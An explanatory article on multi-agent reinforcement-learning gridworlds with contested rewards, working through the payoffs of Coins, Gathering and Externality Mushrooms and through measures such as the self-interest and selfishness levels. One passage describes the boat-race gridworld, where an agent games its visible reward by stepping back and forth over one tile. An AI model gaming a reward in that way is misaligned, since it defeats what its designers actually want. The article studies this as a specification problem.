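# Gridworld tasks with contested rewards, and whether they measure selfishness

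## What is a gridworld with a contested reward?

A gridworld is a simulated board of squares on which one or more computer-controlled agents move one step at a time. Researchers use gridworlds mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Some gridworlds have two agents and a contested reward, which either agent could collect. When one agent collects it, the other loses something or goes without. Researchers often call a policy selfish if it takes the contested reward and prosocial if it leaves one it could have collected.

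Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) use small boards in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to make the learning problem very simple and limit confounding factors in experiments. They concede that such environments are highly abstract and not always intuitive.

### One agent and an apple

In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, an agent occupies one square and can only move left, right, up or down. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. Boards are at most ten squares by ten, and each episode lasts up to 100 steps, after which the board resets.

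Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the exchange between an agent and its environment as a loop. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's current state and uses it to choose an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and faces a new state. The agent's observation is what it receives about the board, which may cover every square or only those nearby. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent accumulates more reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

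Take a board of three squares in a row, A, B and C, with an apple on C worth a reward of 1. The agent starts on A with no information about apples. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimate for every pair of square and action: how much reward will follow from doing this here? All the estimates start at zero, so at first the agent wanders. Sooner or later it happens to step right from B, lands on the apple and receives 1, which ends the episode. The method then corrects one estimate:

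new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next square − old estimate)

α sets the size of the correction and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the estimate for "right from B" rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the agent steps right from A, it receives no reward, but the best estimate at B is now 0.5, so the estimate for "right from A" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over further episodes, the estimate for "right from B" approaches 1 and the estimate for "right from A" approaches 0.9. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate then walks straight to the apple.

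On larger boards, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained such networks and reduced the share of random moves from all moves at the start of training to one in ten by the end. Without some random moves, an agent might never find the apple.

### A second agent

In a longer row of five squares, the apple is in the middle and two agents, Red and Blue, start at opposite ends. What Red receives for walking towards the apple now also depends on Blue. If Blue delays, Red gets the apple. If both hurry, they arrive together and a rule for ties has to decide what each receives.

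The formal name for this arrangement is a Markov game. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a two-player Markov game as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. The reward function of player *i* is R*ᵢ*(s, a₁, a₂), where s is the state and a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions. Each player has its own reward, but that reward depends on both players' actions, so one player can lower the other's reward.

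The learning rule need not change. Leibo and colleagues train each agent as an independent learner that treats the other as part of the environment. As Blue learns, Red's environment therefore gradually changes. Red still estimates its own reward, and a loss to Blue affects those estimates only if Blue's response to the loss later changes what Red receives.

The simplest way to deprive another agent of a reward is to reach it first. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes a task called Food Sharing, which has a single food tile. The food never runs out, but only one agent can eat at each step, so an agent that stays on the tile keeps the other from eating, and agents lose points when they go short of food. Taking a reward first can also reduce later rewards. In the commons game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*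 (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and once agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. An agent that empties a patch deprives its rivals of the present apples and everyone, including itself, of the future ones.

An agent can also remove its rival from the board. The agents of Perolat and colleagues carry a "time-out beam", and any agent in the beam's path leaves the game for 25 steps. Neither agent receives a reward or a punishment for the hit. The tagged agent loses its chance at apples while it is away, and the tagging agent gives up a little time chasing and aiming, which pays off only if the absence of a competitor leaves it more to collect. (Gathering, the apple-collecting game of Leibo and colleagues, has a similar beam.)

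The rules can instead lower one agent's score when the other collects a reward. This suits measurement best, because the designer sets the taker's gain and the other agent's loss separately. With a single food tile, the loss is whatever the other agent would otherwise have eaten, which depends on where it stood and how it would have moved.

Researchers use several names for tasks like these, of which "general-sum game" is the broadest. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places games on a range from zero-sum, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to fully cooperative, and calls those in between "mixed-motive". "Motive" here refers to the players' payoffs, which partly align and partly conflict, and not to their psychology. Perolat and colleagues take the term "common-pool resource" from economics. It covers goods such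 as fisheries, where it is hard to keep anyone out and every unit taken leaves less for the rest.

The term "sequential social dilemma" comes from Leibo and colleagues and has the most exact definition. In a classic social dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player makes a single choice to cooperate or defect. In a gridworld, a player cooperates or defects through a long run of steps, so Leibo and colleagues apply the two labels to whole policies, play the policies against each other, and compare the scores. To qualify, a game must give a player a higher score for mutual cooperation than for mutual defection, for being the lone cooperator, or for an even mixture of exploiting and being exploited. Defecting must also score higher than cooperating when the other player cooperates, when the other player defects, or in both cases.

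### The rules of Coins

Coins, also called the Coin Game, is close to the simplest version of the penalty kind of task. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced it on a five-by-five board. One player is red and the other is blue, and red and blue coins appear on the board. A player collects a coin by moving onto it, and the two players' scores change as follows.

| Coin collected | Reward to the collector | Reward to the other player |
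|---|---|---|
| The collector's own colour | +1 | 0 |
| The other player's colour | +1 | −2 |

In the version of Coins in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), one coin lies on the board at a time, and when a player picks it up, a new one appears with a random colour in a random place. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), a library of multi-agent environments, calls the game a common benchmark but recommends a different one for general-sum research because earlier work had found problems with Coins. Researchers have kept using Coins. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses the same rules to test vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and Lee and colleagues (November 2026) test learning methods on the game.

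Suppose a blue coin lies one step from Red. If Red takes it, Red gains 1 and Blue loses 2, so their combined reward falls by 1. If Red leaves it, neither player's reward changes. Red therefore ends up 1 ahead by taking the coin, unless Blue plays differently later because of the loss or Red had a better use for the step.

Two players who both grab everything end up, on average, with nothing. Follow one coin from Red's point of view, and assume that the players are equally quick and that the coin's colour has no bearing on who reaches it. Red collects it with probability 1/2 and receives 1 whatever its colour. Blue collects it with probability 1/2, and half the coins that Blue collects are red, so with probability 1/4 Red loses 2. Red's average per coin is

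1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0

and Blue's is the same. Foerster and colleagues state the result without the working, and *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) uses the pair of scores (0, 0) as the mark of failed cooperation in this game.

The assumption that both players are equally fast affects their individual scores but not the total. If both ignore colour and Red reaches a share *p* of the coins, Red averages *p* − 2 × (1 − *p*)/2 = 2*p* − 1 per coin, and Blue averages 1 − 2*p*. For example, a Red that wins six coins in ten averages 0.2 per coin and Blue averages −0.2. Each player therefore gains exactly what the other loses. If each instead collects only its own colour, both average 1/2 per coin, because half the coins are each colour. They may collect fewer coins, since a player sometimes has to cross the board for a coin that the other was standing beside, but every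 coin collected adds 1 to the total.

Measured scores are close to this. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some pairs of agents on each agent's own reward and other pairs on the sum of both rewards, then had them play games of a fixed length. The agents trained on their own reward picked up coins of every colour and averaged 2 points per game against each other. The agents trained on the sum learned to collect only matching coins and averaged 68.

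### The reward an agent sees and the score it does not

Every number in Coins so far is a reward that some agent receives. A researcher may also want to judge the agents by a measure that none of them receives as a reward. To allow for this, Leike and colleagues gave each environment in their 2017 suite a reward function, which the agent observes and learns from, and a performance function, which it never observes. The performance function measures "what we actually want the agent to do", in the words of DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*.

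Their boat race shows how much the reward and the hidden score can differ. The designers want the agent to sail clockwise round a track, and it receives a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much reward as racing does, but adds nothing to the hidden score, which counts net laps. Leike and colleagues call a task where the two functions differ a specification problem. If the functions are the same and the task is difficult for another reason, such as a board that changes after training, they call it a robustness problem. The two learning algorithms they tried optimised the visible reward quite well and did poorly on the hidden scores. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to deal with a score it could not see. They grant that such a test can be seen as unfair to the agent,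 but argue that real designers will also write down rewards that leave out part of what they care about.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" leaves multi-agent problems out of its suite because, it says, they were harder to specify as gridworlds, not because they were unimportant. The closest task to a multi-agent problem is one where a "friend" or a "foe" hides a reward in one of two boxes. Both are simple prediction routines that collect nothing themselves, so the agent cannot deprive them of anything.

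With two agents, it is less obvious what the hidden score should be, which is probably part of the difficulty. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives, and report four: the total reward, how equally the agents share it, how late in the episode they collect it on average, and how little they tag each other. For Coins, which treats its players symmetrically, the sum of the two rewards is reasonable, and Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise it. They add that people also care about how a total is divided, so the sum may be the wrong standard in other games.

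Pihlakas extends the code of the 2017 suite to support several agents and several scores. In Food Sharing, an agent earns a cooperation score each time it lets the other agent eat, and the framework allows designers to hide such scores from the agents. If the cooperation score is part of the reward an agent learns from, stepping aside is another way to collect reward, so the behavior needs another explanation only when the score is hidden.

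### Behaviour and motive

Here, selfish behaviour means behaviour that raises an agent's own reward at another's expense, whatever its cause. So Red behaves selfishly whenever it steps onto a blue coin, and a log of moves and scores can confirm this. An agent has a selfish motive if it acts for its own reward and gives another's welfare no weight. The log doesn't record why Red stepped onto the coin, so it doesn't show whether Red had a selfish motive.

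Red's move onto the blue coin could have several explanations. It might be one of the random moves that training includes. Red's network might not distinguish the colours, since either coin gives Red a reward of 1 and only Blue receives the penalty. Red might register the loss to Blue and disregard it, or it might favour the coin because of the loss, which would be spite. The move looks the same in every case, but only an agent that acts for its own reward and disregards the loss clearly fits the definition of a selfish motive.

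Published descriptions of these tasks often mix the two claims. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines rewards as "special numerical values that the agent seeks to maximize over time", so the basic vocabulary already includes a word for purpose, "seeks". Lerer and Peysakhovich use "selfish" training to mean that each agent's learning signal contains only its own reward. The word describes the signal, not what the trained network responds to. Leibo and colleagues write that a policy of tagging rivals "is motivated by" the chance to take all the apples. Foerster and colleagues give a selfish explanation for cooperative behaviour, reporting agents that mostly leave each other's coins alone "out of self-interest".

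*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) studies how observers infer motives from behaviour. It describes Coins as a game in which players can pursue selfish or prosocial goals, efficiently or inefficiently, and hypothesises that this lets an observer infer what another player intends. The hypothesis is about what observers infer, and an observer can confidently judge the intentions of a player whose network does not distinguish red from blue.

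## How does a contested reward differ from a shared one?

How much an observer can learn from Red's step onto a coin depends on how that step affects each agent's reward. A reward is independent if collecting it affects only the agent that collects it. A shared reward goes to both agents no matter which one obtains it, so an agent that cares only about itself and an agent that cares about both each have reason to pursue it. With a contested reward, the agent that takes it gains and the other loses, so these two kinds of agent may act differently, depending on how the gain compares with the loss.

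### Three mushrooms on one board

Externality Mushrooms, a gridworld from the Melting Pot suite of multi-agent tests, puts several kinds of reward on the same board. In the version that Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use, five agents walk about eating mushrooms, and a mushroom's colour determines who profits. A red mushroom pays 1 to its eater. A green one pays 2, which all five agents split. A blue one pays 3, which the four other agents split while the eater gets nothing. (A fourth kind, orange, destroys red mushrooms and gives the agents a way to punish each other.)

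| Mushroom | To the eater | To each of the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

Red mushrooms are the closest of the three kinds to an independent reward. Eating one leaves one fewer for the other players, but eating a mushroom of any colour makes more of that colour grow.

Let *w* be the weight an agent gives another agent's reward relative to its own. At *w* = 0 it counts only its own reward, and at *w* = 1 it counts everyone's equally. If it considers only immediate payoffs, a red mushroom is worth 1 to it, a green one 0.4 + 1.6*w* and a blue one 3*w*. Red is worth the most when *w* is below 1/3, and blue is worth the most when *w* is above 1/3.

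The green mushroom is never worth the most to an agent, however much or little the agent cares about the others. At *w* = 1/3, red and blue are both worth 1, while green is worth about 0.93. So an agent equally close to all three would never eat green if it considered only the immediate payoffs. This is odd, because Willis and colleagues label green the prosocial mushroom. An agent that does eat green must have some other reason, such as a shorter walk or an interest in what grows afterwards.

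### Changing the numbers in Coins

Most work on Coins keeps the original payoffs. They appear in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026). Some researchers have used other payoffs. In the table, the "owner" is the player whose colour matches the coin's, and the "taker" is another player.

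| Version | Taker | Owner | What taking does to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical Coins | +1 | −2 | Costs the owner twice what the taker gains |
| Smaller penalty | +1 | −1 | Moves one point from owner to taker |
| No penalty | +0.2 | 0 | Removes a coin worth 1 to the owner |
| Canonical, plus 2 per step for both | +3 | 0 | Leaves the owner with 0 for the step instead of 2 |
| Collect | −1 | +2 | Helps the owner |

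With the smaller penalty, taking the other player's coin leaves the players' combined reward unchanged, so an agent that counts both players equally has no reason to prefer taking or leaving it. This version is best treated as hypothetical. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) gives the penalty as 1 in its text, but the experiments probably used the canonical game, where the penalty is 2. A figure caption gives the penalty as 2, and the paper reports that players who ignore colour average 0, which is true only with that penalty. With a penalty of 1, they would average 1/4 per coin.

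*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) removed the penalty. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, and nobody's score ever goes down. Taking the other player's coin now harms its owner only by depriving it of a coin worth five times as much to the owner as to the taker. The players' interests still conflicted. Agents that learned only from their own rewards earned less in total than agents that learned from the sum of all players' rewards.

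A designer who pays human players by their score may also want a game without losses, and can get one by adding a constant to the canonical payoffs, but the effect depends on when players receive it. If both players receive 2 extra points at every step of a fixed-length game, the differences in payoff between choices stay the same. If they receive the 2 points only when somebody picks up a coin, Red gets 3 for taking a blue coin and Blue gets 0. Both get 0 for that step if nobody takes the coin. Blue therefore loses nothing immediately when Red takes it, so the game is closer to the no-penalty version.

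*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) introduces Collect, a game that reverses the signs of the rewards in Coins. Four agents each move about in their own room, where coins of several colours appear. An agent that picks up another agent's coin gets a reward of −1, and the coin's owner gets +2. The selfish policy is therefore to leave other agents' coins alone, and the helpful policy is to take them. An agent that walks past every coin of another colour would look the same on video in both games, but in Collect it is withholding help.

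### The threshold for taking

Suppose a blue coin lies next to Red in the canonical game, and Red compares taking it with a step in which nothing happens. Red counts its own reward in full and Blue's at weight *w*:

value of taking = 1 − 2*w*

value of leaving = 0

Red takes the coin if 1 − 2*w* > 0, which means *w* < 1/2. Some researchers express the weight as an angle θ, called social value orientation, and have the agent maximise cos θ × (own reward) + sin θ × (other's reward). Dividing by cos θ gives *w* = tan θ, so Red takes the coin if θ is below about 26.6 degrees.

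This limits what we can infer from Red taking a coin. A Red with *w* = 0 and a Red with *w* = 0.4 both take every blue coin within reach, so their behavior is identical and selfish. Only the first has a selfish motive, because the second counts a loss to Blue at 40% of a loss to itself. Leaving a coin is no more informative, since agents with *w* = 0.6 and *w* = 1 both do it.

An agent that gains *g* by imposing a loss of *L* on another takes the reward if *w* < *g*/*L*, where *w* is the weight it gives the other agent's reward relative to its own. With a gain of 1, reducing the penalty from 2 to 1 raises the threshold from 1/2 to 1, so even an agent that cares about Blue nearly as much as itself will take the coin. A penalty of 10 would lower the threshold to 1/10. Taking the coin would then be better evidence that Red gives Blue's reward little or no weight, provided that Red's network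 registers the loss at all.

### What happens to a coin that Red leaves

The calculation above covers only a single step. A blue coin that Red leaves usually goes to Blue, who earns 1 from it. If Red expects this, it counts Blue's loss from a taken coin as 3, the penalty of 2 plus the missed reward of 1, and the threshold falls to 1/3, or about 18.4 degrees.

Comparing whole policies gives the same figure. Assume as before that one coin appears at a time and the players are equally quick, and that Blue collects only blue coins. If Red collects only red coins, each player averages 1/2 per coin. If Red goes for every coin, it gets all the red ones and wins half the races for blue ones, so it averages 3/4 per coin and Blue's average falls to −1/4. Red gains 1/4 and Blue loses 3/4, so Red prefers the greedy policy only if *w* < 1/3. In the no-penalty version, the owner loses only the missed reward.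 An agent then takes the other's coin if *w* < 0.2, assuming the owner would otherwise have collected it.

Blue may also retaliate. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes scripted partners for Coins that collect only their own colour until the other player takes one of theirs. One of these partners responds to a single taken coin by collecting both colours for the next 100 steps. If Red expects this partner to take even one red coin in response, Red gains 1 now by taking the blue coin but loses 2 later. Red would then leave the coin even if it gave no weight to Blue's reward.

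Then there is the question of when the next coin appears, and versions of the game differ on this.

- In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), coins appear periodically during an episode of 500 steps.
- In the library of Rutherford and colleagues, a new coin of the same colour replaces each one that a player collects. If there is a coin of each colour on the board, Red can leave the blue one and still have a red one to go for.
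- In Phan (2021), in *Searching with Opponent-Awareness*, a new coin appears only after a pickup, as in the version of Foerster and colleagues.

Under the last rule, if Red leaves Blue's coin, neither player can earn anything until Blue reaches it. Taking the coin changes the combined reward by −1, and leaving it for Blue changes it by +1, a difference of 2. But if the two players would have earned more than 2 between them during the wait, their total is higher when Red takes the coin. If they normally earn one point between them every two steps, for example, that happens once the wait exceeds four steps. An agent that counts both players equally would then take the other's coin, and an observer who scored it by colour would call it selfish.

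Phan's results show why colour alone is a poor measure. The agents planned by simulating possible moves on a three-by-three board, in episodes of 50 steps. Those that allowed for how the other player would adapt picked up coins of their own colour more often than the rest. When Phan gave them a larger simulation budget, the share of coins they took in their own colour fell, but the pair's total reward rose. Phan attributes this to the respawn rule, which creates a trade-off between looking for one's own coin and making new ones appear. If a share *p* of *N* coins goes to the player of the matching colour, the combined reward is *N*(2*p* − 1), so twenty coins at 80% give 12 and thirty coins at 75% give 15.

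Even the rule for ties can change the payoffs. In the library of Rutherford and colleagues, two players who reach a coin together both collect it. If the coin is blue, each player gets 1 for collecting it, and Blue still loses 2 because Red collected it too. The one-step calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same to an agent however many it has, which is untrue of tasks with diminishing returns, such as one in which agents share battery charge.

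### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

So far *w* has been a property of Red. The same arithmetic can describe a contract. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, every agent agrees in advance to keep a share *s* of its future rewards and to divide the rest equally among the other agents. They call this reward exchange. With *n* agents, agent *i* ends up with

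R′*ᵢ* = *s* R*ᵢ* + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

where R*ᵢ* is what it earned in the game. At *s* = 1 nothing changes hands. At *s* = 1/*n* every agent receives an equal share of the total, so each does best by making the total as large as possible.

Losses change hands too. If Red takes a blue coin in the canonical game, Red keeps *s* of its gain of 1 and bears 1 − *s* of Blue's loss of 2:

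*s* − 2(1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 2

This is positive if *s* > 2/3, so Red takes the coin if it keeps more than two-thirds of its own reward. At exactly two-thirds, Blue's reward has half the weight of Red's own, which is the same threshold of 1/2 as before.

The motive can be quite different, though. Under a contract with *s* = 0.6, a Red that maximizes only its own income leaves the blue coin because it would bear 40% of the damage. Willis and colleagues designed the scheme for such agents and contrast it with methods that rely on prosocial preferences.

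The self-interest level, *s*\*, is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for each of them, whatever the others do:

*s*\* = max { *s* : R′*ᵢ*(cooperate, others) > R′*ᵢ*(defect, others) for every agent *i* and every choice by the others }

At the exact boundary, an agent is indifferent. Willis and colleagues calculate the boundary value, *s*\*, for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player receives *c* if the other cooperates and a further *d* for defecting. For two players, *s*\* = *c*/(*c* + *d*). In Coins, a single choice about a coin has *c* = 2, the loss you avoid if your partner cooperates, and *d* = 1, so *s*\* = 2/3.

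For whole policies, the race for coins described above gives *c* = 3/4 and *d* = 1/4, so *s*\* is 3/4. Multiplying the race's payoffs by 4 and adding 1 gives 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues use as their standard example.

Adding players changes the level. If the benefit of cooperating is spread over all the other players, the formula becomes *c*/(*c* + *d*(*n* − 1)). With *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, the level is 3/4 for two players, 3/5 for three and 1/4 for ten. The larger groups don't need more concern for others, though. In all three cases the contract gives each other player's reward one-third the weight of one's own, and the share each player keeps falls only because rewards are split among more players.

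### Estimates for larger gridworlds

A formula is enough to find *s*\* when each player has two options. In a gridworld, cooperation comes in degrees and the policies have to be found by training, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated *s*\* by experiment. They used Externality Mushrooms and two seven-agent games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Commons Harvest resembles the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, in which an area stripped of apples stays bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agent spends time cleaning a river.

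The researchers first trained a single agent and then added others one by one, each learning from its own reward. In Commons Harvest, the total reward stayed high with two to four agents but collapsed with five to seven, who ate every apple early in the episode. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered *s* in steps, training for another 9,000 episodes at each step. They started from these selfish policies because, if even these became cooperative at some value of *s*, learning would probably lead to cooperation from other starting points too.

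They repeated the procedure with five random seeds and found the value of *s* with the highest average total. They then estimated *s*\* as the largest value of *s* whose total was not significantly lower than this maximum, using Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group.

| Share kept, *s* | Average total, Commons Harvest | Average total, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
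| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They put *s*\* at 0.29 or above but below 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and from 0.25 to just under 0.29 for Clean Up. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward in Commons Harvest weights each companion's reward two-fifths as much as its own, and one that keeps 0.25 in Clean Up weights it half as much.

The evidence for a difference between the two games is weaker than the evidence for a difference between cooperating and not cooperating. In Clean Up, the result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which passed the researchers' cut-off of 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have fallen in the same range as Commons Harvest.

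Although *s*\* is defined as a property of the game, estimates of it from trained agents also depend on the learning method and on what the agents managed to learn. When training started from agents that had only trained alone, they reached good totals in both games at values of *s* slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. In Commons Harvest, the best total for seven agents was lower than what one agent could collect by itself.

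Externality Mushrooms has no estimate. Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward there. To find out why, Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and defecting policies in every proportion and ran 225 episodes of each mixture. Their definition of a social dilemma requires each additional cooperator to increase the total. In this game the total was highest with one defector, so the game did not qualify. Individual agents also generally did better with the cooperative policy.

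This happens because of how the mushrooms grow. An agent that eats a green one gets only 0.4, but more green ones appear, other agents eat them, and the first agent receives a share each time. Willis and colleagues conclude that eating green is the best strategy "even for purely self-interested agents". A green mushroom gives each of the *n* agents 2/*n*, so an agent training alone received 2 for a green mushroom and 1 for a red one. With two agents, the eater got the same reward from either colour, and with three or more it got less from green. The agents that ate green in the group of five had started training alone, when green gave them the larger reward. Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red and received less reward overall.

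### The older selfishness level

Reward exchange has a predecessor. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, leave each player's reward intact and add a fraction α of the total:

new reward = own reward + α × (sum of all players' rewards)

The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome that is best for the group is also a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its choice alone. When a player can gain by departing from the best outcome, the α needed to stop it is the player's gain divided by the group's loss. Taking one coin in Coins gives the taker 1 and lowers the pair's total by 1, so the level is 1.

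With two players, α gives the other player's reward a weight of α/(1 + α) relative to one's own. When α = 1, this weight is 1/2, so the two measures agree for a single coin. Their scales run in opposite directions, so a hard game has a high selfishness level and a low self-interest level.

They also differ in what they require. Apt and Schäfer require only that one stable outcome be best for the group, even if the players might settle on a worse one, while Willis and colleagues want cooperation to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. In some games no value of α is enough. For example, Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which players choose how much of a resource to use. Near the best outcome, using slightly more does the group almost no harm and still benefits the user, so the ratio of gain to loss has no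 upper limit.

Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, took a first step towards applying the measure to two-player gridworlds. They look for states in which the players face a social dilemma, calculate a level for each, and give the whole game the highest one. Their formula is (*T* − *R*)/(2*R* − *T*), where *T* is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation. It leaves out the exploited player's payoff, so it works only if that payoff is 0. For a single coin in Coins, with *T* = 1 and *R* = 0, it gives −1, which is not a possible level. If 2 is added to every payoff, it gives the correct level, 1. For Clean Up and Harvest, a game similar to Commons Harvest, the calculation was too complex, so they set α by hand. The total improved noticeably at α = 100, but with two players that would be a weight of 0.99, so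 this gives little indication of how small a weight would be enough.

Both measures are calculated from the payoffs, so they stay the same whoever plays, though their names can suggest otherwise. Apt and Schäfer describe theirs as a measure of "the players' willingness to cooperate", and Willis and colleagues use similar language. In the version of Coins with a penalty of 1, reduced to a single choice, each player either takes a point from the other or does not. Each player does best by taking, whatever the other does. But the combined reward is always 0, so the outcome in which both take is as good for the group as any other, and the game's selfishness level is 0.

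## What do agents learn when only their own reward counts?

A learning agent starts without a payoff table showing what it could gain by taking. It has to discover by trial and error that taking increases its reward, and it also has to become good at taking. Researchers usually study this with independent learners, each of which trains only on its own reward.

### Apples and a beam

Gathering, from 2017, is the best-known early experiment of this kind. Leibo and colleagues put two agents on a board with apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove an agent from the board for a fixed time. As in the commons game, a hit brings no reward in itself, so an agent can gain from tagging its rival only through the apples it collects while the rival is away.

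The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps at each setting, in episodes of 1,000 steps, and measured the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fires its beam divided by the time that both agents are on the board. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when tagged agents stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's beam use changed later, it almost always went up.

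A simplified calculation shows why an agent that learns only from its own apples would behave this way. Suppose that tagging Blue takes Red *k* steps, during which Red collects nothing, and that Blue then stays away for *N* steps. If apples are so scarce that Red alone could collect all of them, Red normally gets half the supply and gets all of it while Blue is away. By tagging, Red loses half the supply for *k* steps and gains an extra half for *N* steps, so it collects more apples overall if *N* > *k*.

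Now suppose the apples grow back one and a half times as fast as one agent can collect them. Red collects at three-quarters of its top speed when it shares the apples with Blue, and at top speed when it is alone. Tagging Blue means giving up three-quarters of that top speed for *k* steps to gain one-quarter for *N* steps, so it increases Red's total reward only if *N* > 3*k*. If the apples grow back at least twice as fast as one agent can collect them, Red gains nothing from Blue's absence.

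Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the "conflict-cost". Only the tagged agent serves the time-out, so making it longer need not deter agents from starting a conflict. A longer time-out gives the tagger more time alone with the apples.

### From beam use to "cooperate" and "defect"

A social dilemma needs two kinds of policy, cooperating and defecting, but beam use varies by degree. The formal definition therefore sets two thresholds on a measure of aggressiveness, α. A policy π is classified as cooperating if α(π) < α_c and as defecting if α(π) > α_d. A policy between the two thresholds is neither.

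In the experiment, Leibo and colleagues chose the two groups by where the agents had trained. Cooperators came from settings with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and defectors from settings with scarce apples and long time-outs. The cooperators did fire less, which fits the definition, but no particular beam-use rate separated the two groups.

To find out how many apples policies with each label collected, the researchers drew policies from both groups, matched them against each other for an episode and recorded the rewards, repeating this until the averages settled. These averages form an empirical payoff matrix, a two-by-two table of what each kind of policy earns against each kind of partner. The researchers made a matrix for every combination of apple supply and time-out length, then checked which ones met the conditions for a social dilemma.

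Not all of the games were social dilemmas. Most of those that were had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting earns more whether the partner cooperates or defects. An aggressive agent can remove a peaceful partner by tagging it, then collect everything. Against an aggressive partner, it still gets some time alone because the two tend to take turns tagging each other, whereas a peaceful agent would get none.

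Beam use is an imperfect measure even of the behaviour it stands for. It counts shots whether or not they hit anything. Firing is one of eight actions, so an agent that still makes one move in ten at random will fire by accident on about one step in eighty. The rate also depends on the rival, since an agent has less use for a beam if its target has learned to dodge.

### Patience, experience and network size

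In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the learners but kept the same games, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a moving prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. They measured defection in Wolfpack by how often a wolf captured the prey alone. Some cooperative wolves met before going after the prey, and others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

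The researchers varied three properties of the learners.

| Change to the learner | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Future rewards count for more | Rises | Rises |
| Larger store of past experience to train on | Falls | Falls |
| Larger neural network | Rises | Falls |

Tagging costs an agent time now and brings apples later, so an agent that discounts the future steeply has little reason to learn it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 20 steps away is worth 82% of an apple now. With a factor of 0.9 it is worth 12%. In theories of repeated games, patience usually helps cooperation because a patient player cares more about retaliation. In Gathering it made agents more aggressive, except where apples were so plentiful that tagging had no point. (Leibo and colleagues offer this explanation for Gathering only, and give none for the same effect in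 Wolfpack.)

The network trains on samples from the store of experience, which holds recent moves and their results. The researchers compared stores of 100,000 and one million moves. They suggest that a larger store gives each agent more practice against the other's current habits. In Gathering, this improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate.

Network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games because larger networks were better at learning policies that depend on the other agent's movements. To tag a rival, an agent has to track it, face it and hit it twice, whereas it can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other agent. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because an agent has to keep track of its partner.

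This rules out reading the Gathering result as evidence that more capable agents are more selfish. If a larger network made agents more selfish, cooperation should have changed in the same direction in Wolfpack as in Gathering. Two games can also have the same payoff matrix and still produce different behaviour, because the matrix doesn't include how hard each policy is to learn.

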